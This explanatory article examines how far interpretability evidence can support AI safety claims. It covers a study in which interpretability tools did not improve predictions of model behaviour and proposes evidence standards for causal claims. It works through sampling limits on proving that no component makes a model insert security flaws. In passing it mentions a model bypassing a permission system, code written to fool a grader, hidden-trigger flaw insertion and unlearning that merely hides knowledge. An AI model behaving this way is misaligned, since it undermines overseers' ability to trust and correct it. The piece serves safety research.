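None of the tools improved the predictions for either target model or any of the three families of predictor, and an overnight search by Claude Fable 5 for better prompts and settings didn't help. The agents did use the tools, and sometimes benefited. On the random-number problem, the natural-language autoencoder's output described the model as probably generating a number between min and max, which pointed to the parameter names. But in other cases the tools missed the relevant information or misled the agent.

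The outputs usually mentioned the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, both of which the agent could already see in the conversation, but almost never a connection between them. For edits that did change the behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder's output contained an explicit statement that one caused the other in only 0.6% of cases. In terms of Pearl's hierarchy, the tools provided associations for answering questions about interventions.

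The study doesn't test ablation or patching, because Karvonen and colleagues excluded tools that intervene on the model. An agent could have used them to run something close to the experiment it was supposed to predict. Most of the behaviours were fairly simple, such as coding mistakes and odd choices in stories. More sophisticated behaviour, such as writing code to fool a grader, may have clearer internal representations.

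Similar tools have done better at finding behaviour that researchers planted. Anthropic reports that agents with a natural-language autoencoder were better than baselines at finding out why an intentionally misaligned model misbehaved. A behaviour added by narrow training may be unusually easy to spot in the activations, so this success may not carry over to behaviour that arises naturally.

Karvonen and colleagues conclude that causal claims based on these tools should count only as suggestive evidence. They apply this to claims in system cards, such as the claim that a model viewed its bypass of a permission system as legitimate. That is reassuring only if the model wouldn't have bypassed the system without viewing it as legitimate, which a readout can't establish. They also point out that most case studies in system cards don't report what a reader could have concluded from the transcript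 alone, so it's unclear how much the internal evidence added.

### Requirements for four kinds of claim

The following table is a synthesis of these proposals and the tests behind them. No lab, regulator or standards body has adopted it.

| Claim | Evidence to require | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| A component matters | Ablation or patching on held-out prompts; a larger effect than matched random components; similar results with different replacement values; a check for self-repair | What the component does, and whether it matters on other prompts |
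| A set of components suffices | High faithfulness under a stated ablation, with a confidence interval and results for individual prompts; a completeness check for missing backups | Whether another set would also suffice |
| A component has a stated meaning | Correct predictions of when it is active on new inputs, including near misses; patches that change only the stated fact and have the predicted effect; the same result in new contexts | Whether it also responds to something nobody tested |
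| No component does X | A size threshold and a limit on how many components could exceed it; joint ablations; prompts that bring out X; a search that can find planted examples of X | Whether the model can do X in some other way |

All four rows require the effect metric, the prompts and the exact model version. A claim needs everything in its row if it is the only support for part of a safety case. A claim used only to suggest leads needs less, because a later experiment will test it.

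The third row includes near misses and new contexts because a component can pass simpler tests for the wrong reason. Quirke's heads, for example, passed ablation and decoding tests but failed the transfer test.

### Showing that no component does X

A developer might want to make a negative claim in a safety case, such as that no component makes a model insert security flaws into code. Suppose a researcher measures how much each component affects the model's preference, in logits, for a flawed version of a program over a secure one. The researcher has already patched the components with the highest importance scores, and 10,000 remain untested. The researcher ablates 300 of these at random and finds no effect above 0.05 logits.

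If a share *p* of the 10,000 components exceeded the threshold, the probability that the sample contained none of them would be about

$$(1-p)^{300}$$

This falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%. With 95% confidence, then, up to about 1% of the components, or 100, could still exceed the threshold. An exact calculation, which allows for the fact that no component is drawn twice, gives 97. Larger samples reduce the number slowly:

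| Components tested, with no effect above the threshold | Components that could still exceed it |
|---|---|
| 300 | 97 |
| 1,000 | 28 |
| 3,000 | 8 |
| 9,500 | 0 |

The researcher has to test 95% of the components to rule out even a single exception by random sampling. A good importance score can help, because the components that matter most are then likely to be among those already patched. The random-subset test for AtP* can also put an upper bound on the size of a missed effect. But the bound on the number of exceptions doesn't depend on any assumptions about the score, so it is easier to defend.

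**Joint effects** are a more serious gap in the evidence. If 97 components each had an effect just above 0.05 logits and the effects were additive, together they would change the preference by almost 5 logits. Redundant components are even harder to find, because ablating all 10,000 components one at a time would still miss them.

There are about 50 million pairs among 10,000 components, too many to test one by one. Ablating random groups tests many pairs at once. If each run removes a random 5% of the components, both members of a given pair are removed in 0.25% of runs, or about 2.5 times in 1,000 runs. Three interchangeable components are all removed together about once in 8,000 runs on average. Removing 500 components also does other damage, which could hide the effect of removing the pair or trio.

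The result also applies only to the prompts tested. If a component inserts flaws on one request in 1,000, a random sample of 100 requests has a 90% chance of containing no such request. If the behaviour depends on a secret trigger phrase, adding more ordinary requests won't help. The researcher needs to find prompts that bring out the behaviour, or at least search seriously for them.

Importance scores validated on one model need to be tested again on other models, including later versions of the same model, because further training can change what a component does. Training can also make a capability hard to elicit without removing it. Shone and Dunlap studied models that had undergone "unlearning" to remove hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, and found that most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead. If evaluators ablate components only on prompts where such a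 model fails to use the knowledge, they could easily conclude that no component holds it.

How reassuring a failed search is depends on how likely it was to find a problem if one existed. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden tendency to insert flaws. If a search that would detect this tendency 80% of the time finds nothing, the chance falls to about 2%, but if the search would detect it only 20% of the time, the chance falls only to about 8%. This supports Nanda's view, quoted by Henry, that interpretability may be able to demonstrate misalignment but failing to find any "tells us little".

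Researchers can estimate the success rate by planting the behaviour in copies of the model and asking a team that doesn't know the details to find it. If the team finds 18 of 20 planted cases, its success rate on cases of that kind is at least 72%, with 95% confidence. This estimate is probably too high for behaviour that arises naturally, because the tools in the CHIVE study helped with planted behaviour but not with natural behaviour.

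The sampling result in this example supports a much narrower claim than the developer wanted. With 95% confidence, at most 97 of the 10,000 components change the preference for flawed code by more than 0.05 logits when ablated alone on the tested requests. That claim could support a safety case that also includes code review, behavioural tests and a monitor with a known detection rate, but it can't replace them.
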